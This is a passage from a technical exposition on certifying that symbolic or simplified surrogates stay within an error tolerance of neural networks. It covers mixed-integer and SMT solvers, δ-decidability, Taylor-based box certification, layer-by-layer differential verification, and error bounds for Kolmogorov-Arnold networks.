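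A reported proof may also be wrong, because the guarantee applies to the mathematical method and a program may not implement it correctly. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier tool reportedly verified 96 of 100 images for one sigmoid network, but their own attack found counterexamples that left at most 92 verifiable. Unless those counterexamples were wrong, at least four of the proofs were false.

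## Proving a bound with solvers and Taylor expansions

Branch and bound encloses the discrepancy in a range and then checks whether that range fits within the tolerance. A solver can start from the opposite end, by looking for an input that breaks the claim. If the claim is that the network f and the surrogate g differ by at most ε on the declared domain, the solver searches for

an x in the domain with |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

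If a solver finds an input that violates the claimed bound, that input is a counterexample. To prove the bound, the solver must rule out a violation at every input, which gradient ascent does not do.

In the running example, the search splits into four cases, because the second hidden unit is either off or on and the network is either above or below the formula. With a tolerance of 0.07, a counterexample would have to satisfy one of these conditions:

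- Unit off, network above: (x − 0.25)² < −0.0075, which is impossible.
- Unit on, network above: (x − 0.75)² < −0.0075, which is impossible too.
- Unit off, network below: x(x − 0.5) > 0.07, but this product is never positive for x between 0 and 0.5.
- Unit on, network below: (x − 0.5)(x − 1) > 0.07, but this product is never positive for x between 0.5 and 1.

This proves the claim for a tolerance of 0.07. With a tolerance of 0.06, the first condition becomes (x − 0.25)² < 0.0025. Every x strictly between 0.2 and 0.3 satisfies it, and any one of them refutes the claim.

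### Encoding each ReLU with a switch

Mixed-integer linear programming automates this case analysis. A mixed-integer linear programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit with output y and an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the encoding adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

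When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z, and when a = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. In the running example, z is x − 0.5, so the last two inequalities are y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x − 0.5a.

The solver then maximises f(x) − g(x), and afterwards g(x) − f(x). It usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, this allows y to be as large as 0.5x, the upper line from the linear relaxation, so the maximum of 0.5x + y − x² is 0.25. This is too large to prove a tolerance of 0.07, so the solver sets a to 0 and then to 1, and gets a maximum of 1/16 both times. This method is called branch and bound, applied here to the switches. One good bound can rule out many combinations of switches at once.

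The surrogate has to be encoded in the same programme. A linear formula can be included directly, and a decision tree needs one switch per leaf. The square in the running example makes the objective quadratic, which some solvers accept. Including a sine requires replacing it with linear pieces and allowing for the approximation error.

The declared domain can include any linear constraints on the inputs, so it doesn't have to be a box. In *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates*, Haddad, Bynum and colleagues use constraints to tighten their error estimates. Their surrogate is a network that replaces an expensive physical model inside a larger optimisation problem, and they guarantee its accuracy only over the inputs that the problem allows. They demonstrate this on a simple reactor design.

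In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) compared a mixed-integer verifier, MILPEquiv, with their own tool, NNEquiv. NNEquiv passes a set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and then does the same with each piece in the second network. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so a linear programme can find their largest difference there. To save time, NNEquiv approximates some ReLUs and splits exactly only where the approximation is too loose.

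NNEquiv and MILPEquiv were both tested on pairs of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, where the second network was a retrained or smaller copy of the first. At a tolerance of 0.05, NNEquiv proved all four cases, taking between 85 and 327 seconds. MILPEquiv proved one in 320 seconds and exceeded the three-hour limit on the other three. For two networks that read handwritten digits from 64 pixels, MILPEquiv was faster, taking 20 seconds to NNEquiv's 36. Both tools slowed down as the tolerance got tighter. The input regions were limited in size, so these times don't show how either tool would perform on a whole domain.

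In a second test, each tool had two minutes per region to find a counterexample in each of 900 regions. NNEquiv found one in 890 regions and MILPEquiv in 305. But each region was centred on an input at which the networks were known to disagree, so running both networks at the centre would have found a counterexample in every region almost instantly. It makes sense to run the networks on a few inputs before starting a solver.

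### Answers with a small numerical slack

An SMT solver represents the two states of a ReLU as a logical "or": either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. It picks a state for some of the units and passes the resulting constraints to an arithmetic procedure. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver rules out that combination and tries another. Marabou, an SMT-style solver for neural networks, does the arithmetic with an extension of the simplex algorithm for linear programmes, so it can't handle a sine or an exponential directly.

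The solver dReal can. One technique for such formulas is interval constraint propagation, which uses each constraint to shrink the range of possible inputs. In the running example with the unit off and the network above the formula, a counterexample to the 0.07 tolerance would have to satisfy 0.5x − x² ≥ 0.07. (Including equality does no harm in a proof.) We can rearrange this in two ways:

x ≥ 2(0.07 + x²) and x² ≤ 0.5x − 0.07.

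We start with x in [0, 0.5]. Since x² is at least 0, the first inequality gives x ≥ 0.14. Since x is at most 0.5, the second gives x² ≤ 0.18, so x ≤ 0.424. Repeating the step with the new range gives [0.179, 0.377], then [0.204, 0.344]. In the seventh round the lower limit, 0.270, exceeds the upper limit, 0.267, so the range is empty and no counterexample exists on this half. With a tolerance of 0.06, the ranges shrink towards [0.2, 0.3] and never become empty, because every input in that interval satisfies the constraint. With a tolerance of exactly 0.0625, they shrink towards the single point 0.25 and never exclude it.

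A solver that works with finite precision can't settle that last case this way. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) therefore defines a guarantee with a slack δ, which the user chooses. The solver must answer either "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input satisfies the constraints, or "δ-satisfiable", meaning that some input satisfies them after they have been loosened by δ. For a surrogate, the loosened constraint is |f(x) − g(x)| > ε − δ.

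| Tolerance ε | Slack δ | Permitted answer in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | any | δ-satisfiable |
| 0.07 | 0.001 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | either |
| 0.0625 | any | either |

Only an "unsatisfiable" result certifies the bound, and it does so for the original tolerance ε, without the slack δ. After a "δ-satisfiable" result, the user can run both functions at the input the solver returns to check whether the discrepancy exceeds ε. With ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.001, the solver might return x = 0.199, where the discrepancy is 0.0599. This input isn't a counterexample because the discrepancy is below ε, although real counterexamples exist nearby.

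### How hard the question is in general

Teuber and colleagues also proved in their 2021 paper that checking whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent is coNP-complete. A yes/no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. Here that evidence is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running both networks on it. "Complete" means that a fast method for this question would give a fast method for every question in coNP.

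Their proof starts from a problem that is known to be NP-complete: given a ReLU network N and some linear constraints on its input and output, does any input satisfy them all? We can write each constraint as q ≤ 0 for some quantity q. For a given input x, let m be the largest of the values max(0, q + ε) over all the constraints. The proof compares N with a second network whose output is

N(x) + max(0, 2ε − m).

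If x satisfies every constraint, m is at most ε and the added term is at least ε. Violating any constraint raises m above ε and lowers the added term below ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the only constraint is N(x) ≥ 5, so q = 5 − N(x). An input with N(x) = 5.02 gives m = 0.08 and an added term of 0.12, while one with N(x) = 4.97 gives m = 0.13 and an added term of 0.07.

The two networks therefore differ by ε or more at exactly the inputs where N satisfies all the constraints. (The paper counts a difference of exactly ε as a violation.) The second network is not much larger than N, because ReLUs can compute a maximum: max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). So a fast method for finding counterexamples to ε-equivalence would also solve the original problem.

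The problem is just as hard even when the surrogate is as simple as g(x) = 0. The added term is itself the output of a ReLU network, and g stays within ε of that network only if no input satisfies the constraints.

Checking only whether two networks always pick the same class is also coNP-complete, as Teuber and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification*.

These results describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry point out that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice, and that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and better hardware.

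### Formulas that no algorithm can check

If the surrogate is a polynomial, there is an algorithm that always decides the claim correctly. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and the claim becomes a set of polynomial inequalities. Tarski proved that a procedure exists for deciding any statement about real numbers built only from addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers such as "for every x". However, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) notes that the usual technique, quantifier elimination, takes doubly exponential time even for purely linear statements.

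If we add the exponential function, nobody knows whether such a procedure exists. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide certain questions about formulas with a sine. His result covers expressions in one real variable x built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, x, the sine and the exponential function by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm can decide, for every such expression A, whether A(x) ≥ 0 for all real x. If the expressions may also contain absolute values, no algorithm can decide for every A whether A(x) = 0 for all real x.

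This also applies to surrogates. Let the network be f(x) = 0 and the formula g(x) = ε·exp(−A(x)). The exponential is always positive, and at most 1 exactly where A(x) ≥ 0. So the formula stays within ε of the network on the whole real line if and only if A is never negative, and no algorithm can decide this for every A.

The theorem requires the domain to be the whole real line. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly at the integers, a formula with a sine can pick out the integers, and no algorithm can solve all equations in integers. On a bounded interval, sin(πx) picks out only finitely many integers.

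Whether the worst-case error is at most ε becomes decidable if the declared domain is bounded and the check allows a little slack. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows that, for any computable functions and any δ > 0, an algorithm can establish either that the error is at most ε or that it exceeds ε − δ. When both are true, either answer is acceptable. For functions that a computer can evaluate quickly to any desired precision, Gao and colleagues' results imply that the search for a counterexample with slack is in NP, under mild assumptions. In this sense, a sine on a bounded domain is no harder to check than a ReLU network.

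### Surrogates that are easy to compare with each other

Two decision trees are much easier to compare. If each question in a tree concerns one input, every leaf covers a box and gives a constant output. To find the exact largest difference between two trees, we take each pair of leaves, check whether their boxes overlap, and compare the two constants if they do. For trees with 100 leaves each and ten inputs, this requires checking at most 10,000 pairs, with ten interval comparisons per pair.

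This also saves work when someone extracts several trees from one network. If a solver has certified that the first tree is within 0.05 of the network, and the second tree differs from the first by at most 0.02, then the second is within 0.07 of the network, and the solver doesn't need to run again. The shortcut works poorly for sums of many trees, because each added tree multiplies the number of leaf combinations.

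Comparing a tree with the network takes one solver query per leaf, which checks that the network stays within ε of the leaf's constant throughout the leaf's box. The tolerance ε can't be too small, because a ReLU network is continuous while the tree's output jumps between leaves. If two neighbouring leaves output 1 and 2, for example, ε must be at least 0.5 for the network to be within ε of both at their shared boundary.

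### Replacing the formula with tangents

Marabou handles networks but not nonlinear formulas, and dReal handles both but slows down badly as the network grows. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) approximate the formula with tangents, so that Marabou only has to handle linear functions and ReLUs. In their work, the formula is the original, usually a differential equation, and the network is trained to approximate it. The method works just as well for a formula extracted from a network, because |f(x) − g(x)| = |g(x) − f(x)|.

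The method covers the domain with boxes and takes them one at a time. For a box with centre c, it computes the first-order Taylor expansion of the formula,

T(x) = g(c) + ∇g(c)·(x − c),

where ∇g(c) lists the slopes of g at c. With one input, T is the tangent at c. It then computes a lower limit R_min and an upper limit R_max for the remainder, g(x) − T(x), over the whole box.

Second derivatives give one bound on the remainder. If they are at most M in size in every direction throughout the box, the remainder's size is at most ½·M·‖x − c‖². Mathiesen and colleagues get tighter bounds by working through the formula one operation at a time. For a convex function such as the exponential, the tangent is never above the curve, so the remainder is between zero and the larger of its values at the two ends of the interval. For a sine, they also use its range of −1 to 1.

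The bound can work even where the slope is infinite. One test formula contains √x for x from 0 to 1, and √x has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. But on an interval from 0 to 2c, the Taylor remainder is between −√c/2 and 0, which is small if c is small.

With these limits in place, Marabou searches the box for an x with

T(x) + R_max − f(x) ≥ ε or f(x) − T(x) − R_min ≥ ε.

If Marabou reports that no x in the box satisfies the query, the network and the formula differ by at most ε throughout the box. If Marabou returns an x, the program evaluates the real formula there. If the discrepancy is above ε, x is a counterexample, and the program marks the box as uncertifiable. Otherwise the remainder limits were too loose, and the program halves the box. If R_max − R_min is greater than ε, the program halves the box without running Marabou.

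For the running example with ε = 0.07, the tangent to x² at 0.5 leaves a remainder between 0 and 0.25, so the program splits the interval immediately. On the left half, the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625 and the remainder is between 0 and 0.0625. The network equals 0.5x there, so the left-hand sides of the two inequalities are 0 and 0.0625. Both are below 0.07, so the left half is certified. The right half gives the same numbers.

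With ε = 0.06, the remainder on each half is too large, so the program splits again. On the interval from 0 to 0.25, the tangent at 0.125 is 0.25x − 0.0156 and the remainder is at most 0.0156. The second inequality becomes 0.25x + 0.0156 ≥ 0.06, which holds when x is at least about 0.178. If Marabou returns x = 0.25, that point is a counterexample. If it returns 0.18, the true discrepancy is 0.0576, which is below ε, so the program has to split once more.

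With several inputs, the program must also choose which side of the box to halve. It finds the inputs that appear in nonlinear terms of the formula, moves a short distance from the centre along each one, and measures how far T is from the formula. It then gives priority to the inputs with the largest errors. It treats each output separately, so an output that is linear in every input needs no splitting because of the formula. The boxes are independent, so several processor cores can work through them at once.

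The way the formula is written matters here, as it did for interval arithmetic. For a model of a steam governor, Mathiesen and colleagues rewrote sin(x)·cos(x) as ½·sin(2x), which contains x only once.

### Certified boxes and their cost

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on ten systems. The domains were whole regions, such as every water level from 0.1 to 10, not small neighbourhoods of one input. Some of the results, with a limit of one hour for dReal, were:

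| System | Inputs | Hidden units | Taylor method | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 3 layers of 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 and 16 | 4.35 s | 27 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 layers of 64 | 19 s | timeout |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 3 layers of 64 | 69 s | timeout |
| Spacecraft | 7 | 3 layers of 64 | 95 s | timeout |

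The Taylor method certified the whole domain in every case. dReal finished all six of the small networks but only two of the ten large ones. The Taylor method was about 820 times faster for the larger water-tank network, and running on eight cores can explain a factor of about eight at most.

The water-tank formula, 1.5 − √x, is easy to read. The certified tolerance for the larger network was 0.007, about a quarter of a percent of the formula's range on the domain. These networks had been trained to follow their formulas, with a penalty on the largest error in each batch. A formula extracted from an ordinary network may fit less evenly and need a looser tolerance. Still, the Lorenz network from the symbolic-distillation experiments is smaller than the larger steam-governor network, so someone could probably certify a bound on the difference between it and its polynomial formulas.

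A harder test used a network that predicts a whole trajectory. The network first encodes the starting state as a longer list of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the list by the same matrix, which approximates a Koopman operator, and decodes the result. Given a starting state of two numbers, it outputs that state and the next 50. The underlying system is simple enough to have an exact formula for every step.

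On validation data, the network's mean squared error was 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier certified 99.03% of the domain in 163 seconds and found 29 counterexamples. The counterexamples are compatible with the mean squared error, because up to 20% of the predicted numbers could be off by 0.1 without raising it above 0.002.

The 29 counterexamples come from two starting states, because the program counts each wrong output separately and an error at one step tends to persist at later ones. Both states are near a corner of the domain, where Mathiesen and colleagues suspect that training data were scarce. The network doesn't necessarily exceed the error bound throughout the uncertified 0.97% of the domain, since the program stops checking a box after finding one counterexample. An SMT solver would typically have returned a single counterexample and no information about the rest of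 the domain. The certified boxes let a user keep relying on the network in most of the domain and avoid the corner.

The same procedure can compare two networks. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on the Lorenz system, then trained one with five layers of 128 units to imitate it, reducing the number of parameters from about 4.2 million to 67,000. The large network replaces the formula, but the second-derivative bound doesn't apply because the network has kinks, so they used CROWN's backward linear bounds instead.

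The tolerance was 0.6, on a domain 60 units wide in each of its three inputs. The run went through 3,504,327 boxes, certifying each one or splitting it further, and took 89 hours and 13 minutes. This is over 4,000 times as long as the run for the steam governor, which also has three inputs, so the running time doesn't depend only on the number of inputs. The size of the networks, the width of the domain and the looseness of the linear bounds probably all contributed.

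### Using counterexamples to refit the surrogate

A counterexample also shows where the surrogate needs to improve. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) use counterexamples to fit the surrogate, again with a formula as the original and a network as the approximation. A learner trains the network on sampled inputs. A certifier (dReal) then searches the whole domain for an input where the error exceeds the tolerance. If it finds one, they add that input and some nearby ones to the samples and train again. The loop ends when the certifier proves that no such input exists.

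They use the bound to transfer safety proofs. Suppose the formula gives a system's rate of change, and the network's output is always within ε of the formula's. Then every path of the system is also a path of the system defined by the network, with a disturbance of size at most ε added at each moment. If no such disturbed path reaches a dangerous state, the real system doesn't either. The real system can be safe even if some disturbed path does reach a dangerous state, because the disturbance also allows paths that the real system never takes.

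To extract a readable surrogate, we keep the network fixed and refit the formula. Suppose we want a formula x² + c that stays within 0.04 of the running example's network. Fitting c to the samples 0, 0.5 and 1 gives c = 0, and the solver returns the counterexample x = 0.25. Adding this point to the samples and refitting by least squares gives c = 0.0156. The error is now 0.047 at both 0.25 and 0.75, which is still too large. If the solver returns 0.75 next, the new fit is c = 0.025, the worst-case error is 0.0375, and the solver proves the 0.04 bound.

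Minimising the largest error instead of the average squared error would have given c = 1/32 after the first counterexample and avoided one round. Mathiesen and colleagues similarly found that they needed far fewer samples when they added the largest sampled error to the training objective.

The final formula's fidelity on these samples says little about typical inputs, because the solver picked some of them for being difficult.

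The loop of checking and refitting may never end. For example, no constant c brings x² + c within 0.03 of the network, because the smallest worst-case error that any c can achieve is 1/32, or 0.03125. The solver would keep returning counterexamples and we would keep refitting, without learning that the task is impossible.

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes methods that could handle the search for coefficients and the proof of the bound as a single problem. For a surrogate, the solver would determine whether any coefficients keep the discrepancy within the tolerance at every input in the domain. The methods combine interval constraint propagation and numerical optimisation with the same kind of counterexample loop, and their guarantee holds up to a slack δ. The paper demonstrates them on optimisation and control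 problems, not on surrogates for networks. With a tolerance of 0.03 and a slack below 0.00125, such a solver would have to answer "unsatisfiable" for x² + c, so we would know to try a formula of a different shape.

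## Bounding the error component by component

All the methods so far compare the whole network with the whole surrogate. If the two consist of matching parts, we can bound the difference after each part and carry that bound forward to the next. This removes some of the slack that builds up when a verifier bounds the outputs of the network and the surrogate separately. But a difference in an early part can grow before it reaches the output, so we also need to know how the bounds for the parts combine.

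### Comparing two networks layer by layer

Differential verification applies this idea to two networks with the same number of layers, usually an original and a slightly altered copy. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with ReluDiff and followed it the same year with NeuroDiff. At every layer, these tools compute linear lower and upper bounds on the difference between each unit and its counterpart in the other network. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues present in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, bounds these differences with zonotopes.

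VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for the values in each network and another for the difference between them. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. Suppose a layer receives the values u in the first network and v in the second, and computes W₁u + b₁ and W₂v + b₂. If Δ is the old difference, u − v, then the new difference is

W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)v + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term is the difference from the previous layer, multiplied by this layer's weights. The rest is the difference this layer adds, which is small if the two networks have similar weights. The equation is exact, and zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so this step doesn't loosen the bound.

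The effect of a ReLU on the difference between two paired units depends on whether each unit is always on, always off, or able to switch within the region. The difference stays the same if both are always on and becomes zero if both are always off. If only one is always off, the difference is the other unit's output, with a minus sign if that unit belongs to the second network. If one is always on and the other can switch, VeryDiff keeps the old difference and adds a correction for the switching unit, with a new noise variable. If both can switch, VeryDiff bounds the new difference between zero and the old one, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

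Suppose we change one constant in the running example, so that the copy is 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.49). The first units are identical. The inputs to the second units differ by −0.01 at every x, and both units can switch, so their outputs differ by between −0.01 and 0. The networks' outputs differ by the same range, which is exact. Enclosing each network in its own zonotope and subtracting would give a range from −0.26 to about 0.25, because the noise variables for the two switching units would not cancel.

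Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff by comparing networks with copies that had some units removed. For each query, a tool had two minutes on a single processor thread to prove that the two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other on a given region. The speed-ups below cover only the queries that both tools solved.

| | Collision avoidance | Handwritten digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
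| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
| Queries | 306 | 701 |
| Proved by VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| Proved by VeryDiff without tracking the difference | 149 | 23 |
| Proved by α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Median speed-up over α,β-CROWN | 15 | 517 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual units. On the collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff did almost as well without tracking the difference and was usually slightly faster that way, so the tracking can't explain its advantage there. The tracking had a large effect only with hundreds of inputs. VeryDiff also proved more queries than NeuroDiff on both kinds of network (169 to 121 and 457 to 410, on a slightly different property). On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than VeryDiff (110 to 62).

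These gains depend on pairing each unit with one that does nearly the same job. If we reverse the order of the running example's two hidden units, the function stays the same but the weights change a lot. VeryDiff's rules would then pair ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 0.5) and give a final bound of ±0.25 on the difference, although the true difference is zero. Separate zonotopes give the same bound. The weights don't have to be almost identical, though. When Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit networks and trained them further, tracking the difference still raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484. The copies started from the original's weights, so their units probably still corresponded.

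VeryDiff can't help with a single formula such as x², which has no hidden units to pair.

### Close scores and equal decisions

Tracking the difference did not help prove that two classifiers always pick the same class. On digit networks, VeryDiff proved 885 such queries with tracking and 895 without it. On the retrained copies, it proved 1,401 with tracking and 1,433 without it. The extra calculations only took time away from splitting the region.

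The reason applies to surrogates as well. Suppose we know that the first network scores class A above class B, but not by how much. The margin could be close to zero, so if the second network's margin can be even slightly smaller, the second network could score B above A. Even a tight bound on the difference between the margins rules this out only if it is zero in that direction.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same decision only where the first network is confident. A classifier usually turns its scores into confidences with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the confidence in class A is at least δ, then A's score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At 90% confidence, the lead is at least 2.2, so the second network also picks A if its lead for A over every other class is smaller by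 less than 2.2.

The tests of this condition used networks that classify particle jets, with 16 inputs and 5 classes. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. It proved 77 of the others, while α,β-CROWN proved 18.

We can use the same argument to derive a claim about decisions from a certificate for a formula, without a new proof search. If a surrogate matches every class score to within 0.5, the lead of one class over another changes by at most 1, so the surrogate picks the same class as the network wherever the network's confidence is above 73%.

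### How component errors add up

A surrogate can also consist of several formulas, each replacing one component of the network. We then have a worst-case error for each formula and want one for the whole surrogate.

Suppose the network applies the components f₁, f₂, …, f_N in that order, and the formulas g₁, g₂, …, g_N replace them. Let us make the replacements one at a time, starting with f₁. When we get to f_i, the components before it are already formulas and the components after it are still the originals. Swapping f_i for g_i changes that component's output by at most its worst-case error, ε_i. The remaining original components turn this into a change of at most L_i·ε_i in the final output, where L_i is the Lipschitz constant of everything after component i. The N swaps lead from the network to the surrogate, so by the triangle inequality the worst-case error is at most

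L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + L_Nε_N,

where L_N is 1 because nothing comes after the last component.

As before, a product of the individual components' constants can stand in for each L_i. Take ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a formula with a worst-case error of 0.01. An error in the last layer reaches the output unchanged, an error in the ninth layer can double, and an error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. The total is

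0.01·(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 0.01·1,023 = 10.23.

Half of this, 5.12, comes from the first layer. With a constant of 1 per layer, the total would be 0.1, and with 0.5 it would be just under 0.02.

We can't improve the bound of 10.23 without knowing more about the layers. If every layer doubles its input and every formula computes 2x + 0.01, the final error is exactly 10.23. If the formulas alternate between 2x + 0.01 and 2x − 0.01, the errors partly cancel and the final error is 3.41, but we can't assume they cancel when we know only the size of each error.

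To keep the total below 0.1, we could allow each layer to contribute 0.01. The last formula can then have an error of 0.01, but the first formula's error has to be below about 0.00002. So it makes sense to spend more effort on the early components, or on any others whose errors grow a lot in later layers.

### The range each formula receives

Each ε_i has to hold for the inputs that component i receives once the earlier replacements are in place. These inputs can lie outside the range that the component received in the original network.

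Suppose the running example is one component of a larger network and receives inputs between 0 and 1. On that range, the formula x² is within 0.0625 of the component's output. If we replace the preceding component with a formula that has an error of up to 0.2, the inputs can range from −0.2 to 1.2. At 1.2, the original component gives 1.3 and x² gives 1.44, an error of 0.14. The old certificate covers only 0 to 1, so we would need to certify x² on the wider range.

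A formula fitted to data can be inaccurate on inputs outside that data. SymTorch, for example, fits a formula to the inputs it recorded while a component was part of the original network. A formula with a pole just outside those inputs could match the component well until someone also replaces an earlier component, which can shift the inputs toward the pole.

One solution is to work from the first component to the last. For each component in turn, we bound the error accumulated so far, widen the component's input range by that amount, and certify its formula on the wider range. We can also replace the components from last to first. Each formula then receives exactly what its component received in the original network, so we don't need to widen its range. But the later components are already formulas, so we need their Lipschitz constants instead of the originals'. These may be easier to find,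 because we can often read a short formula's slope from its derivative.

### Why Kolmogorov-Arnold networks suit this approach

In a KAN, every learned function has a single input, so we can certify each replacement over an interval instead of a high-dimensional box, for example with a grid of samples and a Lipschitz constant. A KAN with 168 inputs, 16 hidden nodes and 6 outputs needs 168·16 + 16·6 = 2,784 of these checks, one per curve, and they could run in parallel.

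Suppose a small KAN computes c(a(x) + b(y)) for x and y between −1 and 1, and replacing the learned curves a, b and c with sin(πx), y² and the exponential gives the surrogate exp(sin(πx) + y²). Suppose also that each formula is within 0.01 of its curve over the inputs that curve receives. Since sin(πx) + y² is between −1 and 2, the KAN's sum a(x) + b(y) is between −1.02 and 2.02.

Replacing c first changes the output by at most 0.01. Replacing a and b then changes the sum by at most 0.02. The exponential's slope is at most e^2.02, or about 7.54, so this changes the output by at most another 0.151. The surrogate is therefore within 0.161 of the KAN at every point of the square.

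Adding the errors of a and b is not overly cautious here. Because x and y vary independently, both curves can be at their worst points at once, and their errors add up if they have the same sign. In deeper layers, a node's inputs all depend on the same x and y, so their worst cases may never coincide, and the bound will usually be looser.

### Replacing learned curves with line segments

Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, found few earlier publications on verifying KANs. One of these describes a KAN modified to be always monotone, so its output range can be found by evaluating just the two extreme corners of the input box.

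Schwartz and colleagues also want to bound a network's output range, but for ordinary KANs. They replace each learned curve with a chain of line segments and record the largest gap between the two. A mixed-integer solver can handle such chains because each one is a sum of ReLUs. The procedure has these steps:

1. Use interval arithmetic to find the range of inputs that each curve can receive.
2. For each curve and each number of segments, find the breakpoints that minimise the largest gap. A dynamic programme does this by building the best chains from shorter ones.
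3. Estimate how strongly an error in each curve can affect the output, using the slopes of the later curves and the sizes of the weights.
4. Share out a fixed total number of segments so that the weighted sum of the errors is as small as possible.
5. Give the chains to the mixed-integer solver, with an extra variable at each curve that can take any value within the recorded gap.

Step 4 is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to get the most value within a weight limit. Here the items are the possible numbers of segments for each curve.

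The weighted sum in steps 3 and 4 is the same kind of bound as the one above, and Schwartz and colleagues note that it can be loose. It uses each curve's steepest slope over its whole range and ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. But they use it only to decide which curves get more segments. The solver in step 5 works with the individual gaps and computes the output range directly.

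They tested the method on 14 KANs. The largest, with 53,200 parameters, exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds for all but the smallest numbers of segments. On the other 13, which had between 20 and 22,200 parameters, they compared their allocation with one that gives every curve the same number of segments. Some of the resulting output widths, with an average of five segments per curve and every input within 0.01 of zero, were:

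| Network | Parameters | Interval arithmetic | Equal segments | Optimised segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of two inputs | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| Prosthetic | 3,600 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Weather | 22,200 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

The optimised allocation gave the narrowest range for 10 of the 13 networks, tied on one and did worse on two. But the ranges were wide for inputs that varied by only 0.02. For the heat-equation network, the width was still 1.814 when the inputs could vary ten times as much, so most of that width is probably approximation error rather than real variation in the output.

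The published ranges are also not quite proven, because the program measured each gap at 1,000 grid points and left out the correction for how the gap varies between them. Adding this correction would make the bounds sound, though Schwartz and colleagues found it negligible in the cases they examined by hand.

None of these experiments compares a KAN with a readable formula, but the error analysis still applies if we replace the line segments with a named function, provided we widen the later ranges as described above. We need the wider ranges because a sine or an exponential fitted to a curve can overshoot it. A segment joining two points on the curve stays between their values, so replacing curves with segments doesn't widen the intervals from step 1.

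### Turning an explanation into a proof

A readable account of a network can also describe how its parts work together without giving a closed formula for each part. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such accounts to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out from a network's weights which algorithm the network carries out.

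"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trains 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It finds that the head copies the numbers it attends to and gives larger numbers more weight, with the weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The transformers' average accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) is 99.92%.

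Their proofs establish a lower bound on this accuracy. The correct answer in this task is the output of a short program, "return the largest number", so a proof of at least 95% accuracy also proves that the network agrees with this program on at least 95% of all inputs. In general, accuracy instead measures whether a network is right about the world.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. Gross and colleagues compared it with 101 other strategies that use more or less of the explanation, and measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute the bound. The averages for some of the strategies were:

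| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combine worst cases found for pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. It works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network answers correctly when the smaller numbers in a sequence are all replaced by copies of one of them, whichever one is chosen, it also answers correctly for the original mix of numbers.

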